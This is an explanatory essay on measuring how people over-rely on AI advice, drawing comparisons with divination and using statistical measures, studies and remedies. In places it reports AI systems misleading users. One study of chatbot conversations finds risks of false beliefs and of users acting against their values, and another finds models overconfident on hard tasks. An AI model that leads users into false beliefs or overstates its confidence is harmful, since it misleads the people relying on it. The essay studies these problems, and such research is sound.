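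Answering before seeing advice may change how people treat it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. The order could still matter for someone who asks a chatbot because they have no opinion. Choosing an answer first gives that person a position to defend, so an experiment that requires one may understate how easily the chatbot would have persuaded them.

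### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which Campagner et al. (2026) define as follows:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a woman values a house at $300,000, a chatbot says $400,000, and she changes her estimate to $375,000, the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the chatbot, and 1 means she adopted its figure. This measure doesn't use the true price, so it can't show whether she should have changed her estimate.

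For choices between options, the simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed using two rates instead, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them, which amount to this when there are two possible answers:

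- Rate of switching to correct advice = switches to correct advice / all disagreements in which the advice was correct
- Rate of holding out against wrong advice = first answers kept / all disagreements in which the advice was wrong

In this invented example, the advice conflicts with a person's first answer in 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The advice is right in 60 cases, so the person's first answer is right in the other 40.

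| | Advice right | Advice wrong | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Switches to the advice | 45 | 24 | 69 |
| Keeps the first answer | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Switching rate | 75% | 60% | 69% |
| Correct final answers | 45 | 16 | 61 |

This person gave up a correct answer in 24 of the 40 cases where they had one, so their rate of holding out was only 40%. They ended with 61 correct answers, one more than if they had followed the advice every time without reading the question. A researcher who saw only the 69% might still think they judged the advice well, because it was right almost that often. Someone else could also switch 69 times but end with 85 correct answers, by switching in 57 of the 60 cases where the advice was right and only 12 of the 40 where it was wrong.

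### Separating judgment from willingness to follow

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, reduces these rates to two numbers. One is sensitivity, or how well the person tells right advice from wrong. The other is bias, or how readily they follow advice of either kind. If *H* is the rate of following right advice and *F* is the rate of following wrong advice, then:

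sensitivity *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

bias *c* = −½[Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the person in the table, *d′* is 0.67 − 0.25, or about 0.42. A value of 0 would mean they followed wrong advice as readily as right advice. The person with 85 correct answers has a *d′* of about 2.17. The bias in the table is −0.46, and a negative value indicates a tendency to accept advice.

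*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting deepfakes. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Putting these pooled rates into the formulas gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a bias of about +0.63. On average, these people were no better than the person in the table at telling right advice from wrong, but much less willing to follow advice. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

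Resistance to wrong advice varies a lot between tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40% of trials without explanations and about 38% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, anything that makes people more willing to follow it will raise this score.

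Sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely. Even with 100 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.42 runs from about −0.10 to 0.94, assuming the cases are independent. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of the cases that Berger and colleagues analyzed, so 100 disagreements would take about 300 questions. With few cases, a rate may also be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the formula give an infinite result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to the number of suggestions followed and 1 to the total. Someone who followed none of five wrong suggestions would then have a rate of 0.5/6, or about 8%.

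The same paper describes overreliance as being too lenient for the stakes. A level of suspicion that is excessive for a pub quiz can be far too low for a prescription. Suppose one statement in ten is wrong and missing an error does as much harm as changing a true statement. A reader should then change a statement only if its warning signs are more than nine times as likely in a false statement as in a true one. If missing an error does nine times as much harm, the signs only have to be more likely in a false statement than in a true one.

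### How much value people lose

Guo and colleagues measure the cost of bad decisions about advice by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. For the table, suppose that a correct answer earns one point and that the cases come in two kinds which an attentive person could tell apart. Fifty are about tax rules, where the advice is right 45 times, and 50 are about local customs, where it is right 15 times. The calculation needs four scores:

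- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better result of always following the advice and never following it. Here it is 60.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the best possible result with the available information. The ideal person follows the advice on tax and ignores it on customs, which earns 45 + 35, or 80.
- *R*ₘ is the best possible result for someone who switches as often as the real person. They would follow all 50 pieces of tax advice and 19 about customs, for an average of 72.4.
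- *B* is the real person's result, 61.

The possible gain from judging each case separately is *R* − *R*₀, or 20 points. Guo and colleagues divide the part of it that people miss into two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀) = (80 − 72.4)/20 = 0.38

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀) = (72.4 − 61)/20 = 0.57

The person overrelies by Guo and colleagues' definition, because they follow the advice in 69% of disagreements and the ideal person follows it in 50%. But they lose more correct answers by misjudging which advice to follow than by following it too often. If a general warning to trust the chatbot less made them follow its advice less often without choosing better, they would get fewer answers right.

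"Overreliance" in this sense describes how often a person follows advice overall, not a single decision to follow wrong advice. This distinction resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier research. Several studies blamed overreliance because people often accepted wrong advice. But those people did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. The average person in Berger and colleagues' data also followed some wrong advice, but would have done better by following the AI more.

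Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with questions from the law school admission test, in which people followed the AI more often than they should have. Following it too often hurt their performance only slightly, and most of their loss came from following it in the wrong cases. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal person would have gained almost nothing by also considering human judgments, so it would have been hard to fault someone who always followed the AI.

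The method's weakness is that researchers must know how likely the advice is to be right in each kind of case. If every case is unique, they may assume the ideal person knows things that nobody could have known beforehand. Guo and colleagues therefore also group similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate of the best possible score.

### Measures suggested by divination

These scores measure how often people follow bad advice, but not how they keep trusting AI after it fails. The study of divination suggests four further measures. They are proposals, and researchers would need to check whether people who score badly on them also reject wrong advice less often.

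**How far trust falls after an error.** Researchers could compare how far a person's trust falls after each error they notice with the fall that would be correct under Bayes' rule. They could use the design of *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), in which participants solved 30 problems with an AI's advice, learned the correct answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, so the ratings were related to behavior.

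For a Bayesian comparison, participants would instead state the chance that the adviser will be right next time. If they expect an accuracy of *m*, and this expectation carries as much weight as *n* past answers, one error should lower it by *m*/(*n* + 1). Someone who expects 80% based on ten answers should lower that estimate by 7.3 percentage points. If they lower it by only 2, their trust has fallen about a quarter as far as it should. But someone who expects 80% based on 200 answers should lower it by just 0.4 points, so researchers could mistake long experience for stubbornness unless they also measure *n*. A sound excuse for the error also justifies a smaller drop, as a suspect batch of poison did for the oracle's client. Asking about trust frequently may also make people keep count when they otherwise wouldn't. Researchers could check for this by including a group that answers only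 at the beginning and end.

Researchers could measure overreliance by the share of a chatbot's failures that people excuse. After each error, participants would write down why they thought it happened. Raters who did not know the purpose of the study would count the explanations that blamed only the circumstances, such as a badly worded question. The main difficulty is that some of these explanations are true. To account for this, researchers could withhold a necessary detail from the chatbot in half the failures and supply it in the rest. People who blamed missing information equally often in both halves would be making excuses without regard to the evidence. Asking for explanations may also prompt excuses that people would not have thought of themselves.

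**Queries repeated before acting.** Volunteers would record which answer they hoped for and share their chat logs. Researchers would calculate how often they asked again after an unwelcome answer, minus how often after a welcome one. Someone who always asks three times may be checking for consistency, while someone who asks again only after unwelcome answers is probably asking until satisfied. An unwelcome answer may also prompt someone to add a fact they had left out, so raters would have to separate new information from rewording. The logs would also miss questions put to another chatbot. For small decisions, researchers could randomly assign whether the first answer was welcome, so that welcome answers would not tend to be better informed.

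**Failures left out of descriptions.** Participants would keep a diary of advice and outcomes for a few weeks, and then describe the chatbot to someone deciding whether to use it. The share of failures they left out, relative to successes, would be:

1 − (share of failures mentioned / share of successes mentioned)

If someone mentioned 12 of 20 successes and 3 of 10 failures, the measured bias would be 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. They might have forgotten the failures or found them too dull to mention, so researchers should first ask them privately to list everything they remember. Keeping a diary would probably make the measured bias too small, because it makes failures easier to recall. The measure concerns the reputation users give a chatbot, so a person who never mentions its failures may still be careful with its advice.

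### Advice with no correct answer

Nobody can fill in the table for advice about whether to leave a partner. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose judging such advice by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. They suggest that overreliance could mean relying on a model and not achieving the desired outcome. This definition depends too much on luck, because a woman who takes sensible advice about buying a used car and happens to get a faulty one would have over-relied. It also leaves out whether she would have done better without the model.

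Randomized trials can help measure overreliance in groups, though not in individuals. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, participants reported this two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice did not improve people's well-being. This suggests that they gained less than they may have hoped, but it doesn't show that they over-relied on the advice, because well-being may be slow to change and some good advice, such as to have a difficult conversation, is unpleasant to follow.

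It can also be unclear which outcome would be better. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. The researchers surveyed participants daily for four days before the trial and again a month after it. Those who talked to the agent ended the program less committed to their career plans. A commitment scale can't show whether the agent undermined good plans, which would be harmful, or exposed bad ones, which would be helpful.

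Researchers can also measure overreliance by varying the quality of the reasons an AI gives for its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the right moral answer. Another test would be to randomly assign people one of two equally well-written arguments for opposite courses of action and count how many follow the one they receive. For ethical reasons, the decisions would have to be small, such as which of two evening classes to take. If nearly everyone followed the assigned argument, the chatbot's argument would be determining their choices, but this would be harmless for people who had no preference to begin with.

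### Dependence in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people let a chatbot make important decisions for them in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated each of these risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

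The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including dependence on the AI. A user with mild dependence might check with it out of habit, and one with severe dependence could not get through the day without it. In the more serious cases, some users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Conversations with signs of greater dependence were more likely to carry a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment.

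The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Because software made up about 40% of all conversations, the overall average understates the risk in more personal ones. In some of the risky conversations, users accepted tarot readings, astrology and psychic predictions from the chatbot as guidance for major decisions.

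To find actual harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for users who said they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, or had acted on a false belief. Some had sent messages the AI had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since users may never return to report their regret, and most of those with false beliefs still held them.

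Errors by the AI rater could also make the rates too high. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the rater had mislabeled just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of them. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rater that called every moderate case severe would also meet that standard. When looking for users who treated the AI as an authority, the rater also wrongly flagged users who had told the AI to call them "Master".

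User satisfaction is a poor measure of these risks. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of risky conversations in this set seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who left ratings may have changed.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript whether the advice was wrong or whether the user would have judged better alone, so these figures do not measure overreliance directly. They could measure it more directly by collecting message histories from volunteers, as Cheng and colleagues did, and asking the volunteers a month later which advice they had followed and whether they would do so again.

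Ibrahim and colleagues had three AI models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and found that incidents involving overreliance had increased as companies deployed more AI. Such reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but researchers can't use them to calculate a rate, because the database doesn't record how often people relied on AI without incident.

Controlled studies can test whether regular use creates dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes one study in which people talked to an AI daily for four weeks, and another in which people had a single session, then no contact with AI for a month. The researchers measured anxiety, depression, loneliness and social contact before and after. In a similar study of advice, researchers could take the chatbot away after a month and test whether people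 had become worse at making decisions without it.

### Testing a model before release

Developers could run many of these tests before they release a model. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend planting errors in a model's answers and recording whether users follow them, click on sources or ask follow-up questions. For longer conversations, they suggest tracking how much of the model's output users adopt at each turn, because a chatbot can influence how someone sees a problem well before it recommends anything. A user may also accept an argument but reject the recommendation, which a simple count of agreement would miss.

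A release test should report both how often the model is wrong and how often users catch its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that errors become harder to detect as models improve. Suppose an old model is wrong in 10% of its answers and users catch half of these errors, while a new one is wrong in 4% and users catch a fifth. Uncaught errors would fall from 5% of answers to 3.2%, so the new model would mislead people less often. But a user who received a wrong answer would be more likely to believe it, which matters most where a single mistake can do serious harm.

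The participants and the errors also need to be realistic. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most looked at isolated interactions, so they could not show how reliance changes with experience. If a developer plants only obvious contradictions, users will catch many of them, and the developer may conclude that the model is safer than it is. The test should also include missing steps, which Park and colleagues found to be common and hard to notice.

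## When continued trust is justified, and what keeps it accurate

A model that passes every release test will still sometimes be wrong, and a user who keeps trusting it after an error may be right to do so. This is the main objection to comparing AI advice with divination. The chicken oracle's verdicts carried no information, so clients who abandoned it would have lost no accuracy. Current AI systems, however, answer many kinds of question better than most people can. Rejecting every source that has ever been wrong would also mean giving up doctors, maps and memory.

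### The rule for following advice

A sensible rule is to follow advice when the adviser is more accurate than the alternatives on that kind of question. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on two-choice questions and the user is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Only the chatbot will be right in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and only the user in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). When they disagree, the chatbot is therefore right about 79% of the time. These percentages change if the errors are not independent, but the chatbot is still right more often when they disagree. The user should overrule it only for a specific reason, such as two train times that cannot both work.

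People who overrule a good adviser on a hunch tend to be right less often than if they had followed the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI.

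As Raees and Papangelis use the term, people show appropriate reliance when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all advice is merely complying. The distinction matters for a doctor whose job includes catching the system's mistakes. But someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will get more right answers by always following the more accurate source.

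People can also leave a question open, though those with a chatbot seem to forget this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly ended people's willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked for advice less and answered more accurately, but they still suspended judgment far less than people without AI. Advice can be more accurate than guessing and still not accurate enough to act on. If a wrong decision does three times as much harm as a right one does good, acting on advice is better than doing nothing only when the advice is right more than 75% of the time.

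### What one more error should change

Suppose a chatbot has been right 45 times and wrong 5 times on one kind of question, a success rate of 90%. One more error lowers the rate to 88% (45/51), so a user who would be right 70% of the time without it should keep following it. Ten more errors in a row, instead of one, would lower the rate only to 75% (45/60), and by this count the user should still follow it.

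After ten errors in a row, however, the count is a poor guide, because using it means assuming that the chatbot's accuracy never changes. If the chatbot were still right 90% of the time, the chance of ten independent errors in a row would be one in 10 billion. It is more likely that the company has replaced the model or that the questions have become harder. The table shows what a user should believe if they start with a 1% chance that accuracy has dropped to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

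| Further errors in a row | Success rate by simple count | Chance that accuracy has dropped | Expected accuracy of the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% | 85% |
| 2 | 87% | 36% | 66% |
| 3 | 85% | 81% | 37% |
| 10 | 75% | over 99% | 25% |

This user should keep following the chatbot after one error but stop after two in a row, when its expected accuracy falls below their own 70%. The same errors spread over several months would matter much less, because the correct answers in between would raise the chatbot's expected accuracy.

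### Why an overall record misleads

Those 45 right answers out of 50 justify trust only on questions of the same kind. If 40 of the questions were about spreadsheets and the chatbot got them all right, it was right on only 5 of the other 10. A user who relies on the overall 90% when asking about other subjects is trusting a chatbot that got half of those questions wrong.

People who are good at hard tasks are usually good at easier ones too. Anyone who can write complex software can probably count the separate regions in a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) showed that AI models often can't. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 visual problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a user could badly misjudge a model's skill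 at one task from its skill at another.

Models can also be inconsistent on a single task. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests elementary tasks on which people expect perfect consistency, and notes that models fail some of them while making progress on frontier mathematics. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4% for getting easy questions right every time. This standard is demanding, since a model that is right on 99% of attempts will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time. But the score also shows that one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next, even to the same question.

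AI's weak spots may be getting harder to recognize. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks the model's abilities are still uneven, but in ways that are harder to describe than simple errors or invented facts. If so, users will see fewer obvious mistakes that show them which subjects to be careful about.

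A chatbot's record is hardest to keep on personal questions, because they rarely provide the feedback that participants needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. People also make few decisions of each kind, so even a complete record would tell them little. If someone knew that a chatbot had been right about three of their four career moves, and every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 95%. Users can still check parts of the advice. Someone thinking of resigning can verify what the chatbot said about notice periods and pensions, and record those results separately from what it said about their boss.

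### Showing how sure the model is

Users who don't know how often an AI has been right on a kind of question could still benefit from knowing which of its answers are doubtful. The AI's overall track record doesn't show which ones are. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people this record seemed to make them follow the AI more, even when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence in each answer helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

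One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, which users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations, in experiments with 301 participants. The score was how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

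The researchers also had the models express low, medium or high confidence in words, such as "I am not sure". When they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better at judging whether its answers were accurate. But their own answers did not improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. Stated uncertainty is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

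It also helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. These experiments used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A confident answer therefore deserves the most skepticism when the question is hard, which is also when users have the least knowledge of their own to rely on.

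### Warnings, friction and explanations

Many remedies make people reject bad advice by making them reject advice in general. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three remedies on about 400 people, who answered law school admission test questions, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was wrong. One group saw a standing reminder to verify the information, another saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and a third saw an argument that did not state the answer.

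The first two columns of figures show what people did when their first answer differed from the advice. The last two, calculated from those rates, show how many disagreements people would handle well if the advice were right in 50% or 90% of them.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Handled well if 50% right | Handled well if 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
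| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Without the answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer would help when an adviser is right half the time, but do harm when it is right 90% of the time. This conclusion is tentative, because the drops in the use of right advice could be due to chance, and people might behave differently with a better adviser. The reminder did best, although it was the same on every answer and so could not show which answers to doubt. People may stop noticing it after a few weeks.

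The reminder's success did not clearly carry over to a second task, in which people estimated the number of objects in a picture. There, leaving out the final figure reduced the share of good advice that people used at all from 91% to 67%, perhaps because working out the figure seemed like more trouble than it was worth.

Explanations have done little better. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when a model was wrong, people who saw its judgment with its evidence and reasoning were less accurate than people who had no help. People who saw the judgment with only a confidence score were also less accurate, which conflicts with the more favorable result in *Engaging with AI*. One possible reason is that a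 score protects people only if it is low when the model is wrong.

Hiding the model's answer may work better on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, the researchers found no such sign of overreliance.

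Another approach is to interrupt people with questions about the AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared different questions in AI-assisted writing. People were best at judging whether the AI's work contained errors when the questions drew attention to its assumptions. They did worse with "what if" questions than with no questions.

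### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

A warning that helps a trusting user may push a skeptical one further from good advice. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high, but when it was low they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when users rated their trust below 5 out of 10, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when they rated it above 8.

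They tried this with the language model Llama 3.1 and 60 people answering science questions. Half of the people received the adjusted help. At moments of low trust, it reduced their rejection of correct advice from 65% to 44%. At moments of high trust, it reduced their acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 42%. Final accuracy at these moments rose from 58% to 68%.

The effect of supporting reasons and pauses depended on when they were used. In an earlier experiment with a simulated AI, doctors who saw supporting reasons with every diagnosis made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw them. A forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance among people with high trust, but telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not make them use its advice better.

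This method would be hard to apply outside a laboratory because it depends on frequent trust ratings and immediate feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions instead, but they could not reliably detect when it was high or low. They also warn against using such estimates to manipulate people.

High trust is sometimes justified. The doctors were right 74% of the time without help and the simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, so the doctors had little reason to defer to it. If an AI were right 95% of the time, giving doctors reasons to doubt its answers might do more harm than good.

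### Second opinions

The villagers interviewed by Hong and Henrich felt surer that a diagnosis was accurate when several diviners gave the same one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments on how people use second opinions from AI. The 348 participants predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people would want a second date. Their advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

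People gave more accurate final answers with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% right, compared with 70.6%) and the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task. With three advisers, people's use of the advice depended heavily on whether all three agreed.

| Task | Switched to right advice, panel unanimous | Switched to right advice, panel split | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Kept a right answer, panel split |
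|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, people kept far more of their correct answers but also used much less good advice. The researchers did not assign dissent at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of cases that divided the panel. It is reasonable to give a unanimous panel more weight, up to a point. If the programs' errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be right about 93% of the time. But the programs had learned from the same data, as many chatbots have, so their unanimous verdicts were probably less reliable than that.

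### Whether science or vigilance weakened divination

None of these remedies lets a user find out how good a chatbot's advice about careers or relationships usually is. According to Hong and Henrich, societies that faced a similar problem with divination came to hold more accurate beliefs mainly through scientific institutions. Individual clients checked their diviners, but divination still flourished for thousands of years. Even Johannes Kepler, who discovered the laws of planetary motion, produced more than 800 horoscopes.

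Hong and Henrich point to two changes. Scientific education taught people to expect physical causes, so they now distrust divination with chickens before seeing any evidence about it. Scientists came to rely on randomized controlled trials and analyses that combine many studies instead of anecdotes. Most people never run a trial, but many have learned to give trials more weight than a neighbor's story.

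This account is plausible, but the history does not show that trials were decisive. Randomized trials became common only in the mid-20th century, long after European governments had stopped consulting astrologers. Hong and Henrich also describe political pressure. Japan outlawed some practices as superstitions while adopting Western institutions, and Chinese reformers who blamed tradition for their country's weakness wanted to eradicate divination. People may have given up divination because of schools, laws or admiration for foreign technology, without hearing that it had failed a test.

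The first change also gives little protection against bad AI advice, because a scientifically educated person has good reason to expect a chatbot to know something. Finding out how much it knows requires counting its successes and failures.

### A public record for AI advice

Benchmarks already provide part of this count for questions with agreed answers. *Humanity's First Exam* is a good example because it shows repeated failures on easy questions, and because its maker, Google DeepMind, published results in which a rival's model came first. A useful record would also separate results by type of question, so that success in programming could not hide failure elsewhere.

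Testing personal advice would require something closer to a drug trial. Researchers could randomly assign people who face a career decision to consult a chatbot or to use whatever help they would otherwise have used, then ask a year later how the decision turned out. The trial would need this comparison group because the rule for following advice depends on the alternatives. Researchers would also have to register their plans in advance and publish every result.

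Such trials could detect effects that no individual could notice. Suppose that 50% of people are satisfied with a career decision a year later if they made it without a chatbot, and 55% if they used one. A trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Even a perfectly vigilant user could not detect it from experience, because no one makes thousands of career decisions.

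The main practical obstacle is how quickly chatbots change. A drug stays the same while researchers test it, but a company may replace its model several times in a year, so the results might describe a chatbot that nobody can use any more. Researchers could run short trials on every major version and follow some participants for longer to learn whether early results predict later ones. If they do, users could have a reasonably current record of a chatbot's personal advice without waiting a year for each new model.

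## How a model should answer a request to foretell someone's future

Trials could show how well a chatbot's advice usually turns out, but a user who asks whether their own marriage will last wants an immediate answer about one case. A good reply depends on what the user is seeking, which may not be clear from the question alone.

### Requests that sound alike

Someone who asks a chatbot for a tarot reading at a party wants to be amused. The same is usually true of someone who asks it to interpret their BaZi, a Chinese chart of eight characters derived from the year, month, day and hour of birth, and then compares the result with a friend's. A lecture about evidence would spoil their fun and tell them nothing new.

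A man who asks whether he is destined to have children may believe, or half believe, that the answer already exists and that a reading can reveal it. A student who asks whether she will finish a nursing course is instead asking for a forecast, which data could inform because colleges keep records of how many students finish.

Other people phrase a decision as a request for a prediction. Someone who asks "Will I be happy if I move to Leeds?" probably wants help deciding whether to go. The question has no answer yet, since their happiness depends partly on what they do there.

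"Will I get the job?" could be any of these requests. The context often shows which one the user means, for example if they have just named three cards or mentioned an interview on Thursday. If it doesn't, the chatbot should allow that the user may be sincere, because a joking prophecy could frighten someone who believes it, while a serious reply to a joke would only be dull.

### How much of a life anyone can predict

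Data can improve forecasts about individuals, but often not by much. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. A long-running study had followed more than 4,000 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. The organizers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on these families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

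The organizers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for predicting every outcome exactly. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average (1 − √0.8). If predicting the average missed a child's grades by 0.70 points, the best model would miss by about 0.63. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

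Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. Some of the prediction error came from having too few families to learn from, and a larger study could reduce it. But some came from events that happened after the survey or that the survey didn't cover, and no algorithm could have inferred those from the data.

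Research on couples has found similar limits. *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 studies of 11,196 couples. What people said about their relationship accounted for up to 45% of the variation in its quality at the time, but only up to 18% at the end of each study. Changes in quality were largely unpredictable. A chatbot given a long description of a marriage may therefore be able to judge how happy the user is now, but the description is much less useful for predicting how happy they will be in a few years.

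Figures for whole populations are more reliable. *First Marriages in the United States* (Copen, Daniels and colleagues, 2012), based on a national survey from 2006 to 2010, gives a woman's first marriage a 68% chance of lasting at least 10 years and a 52% chance of lasting at least 20. A marriage that has lasted 10 years therefore has about a 76% chance of lasting another 10 (0.52/0.68). These are base rates, meaning how often something happens in a group, and they don't account for anything particular to the couple.

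A couple could learn less from even a very accurate test than it seems. Suppose one marriage in ten ends within five years, and a test correctly identifies 90% of those that will end and 90% of those that won't. Of 1,000 couples, the test would correctly warn 90 and wrongly warn another 90, so a warning would be right only half the time.

A chatbot usually has far less information than the teams in the Challenge had, perhaps six messages from one partner. Developers could test it by giving it survey answers from people whose later outcomes researchers have recorded but not yet published, and asking it for probabilities. They should compare its score with that of a simple four-variable model, because a forecast can beat chance and still add nothing to a few basic facts.

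### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

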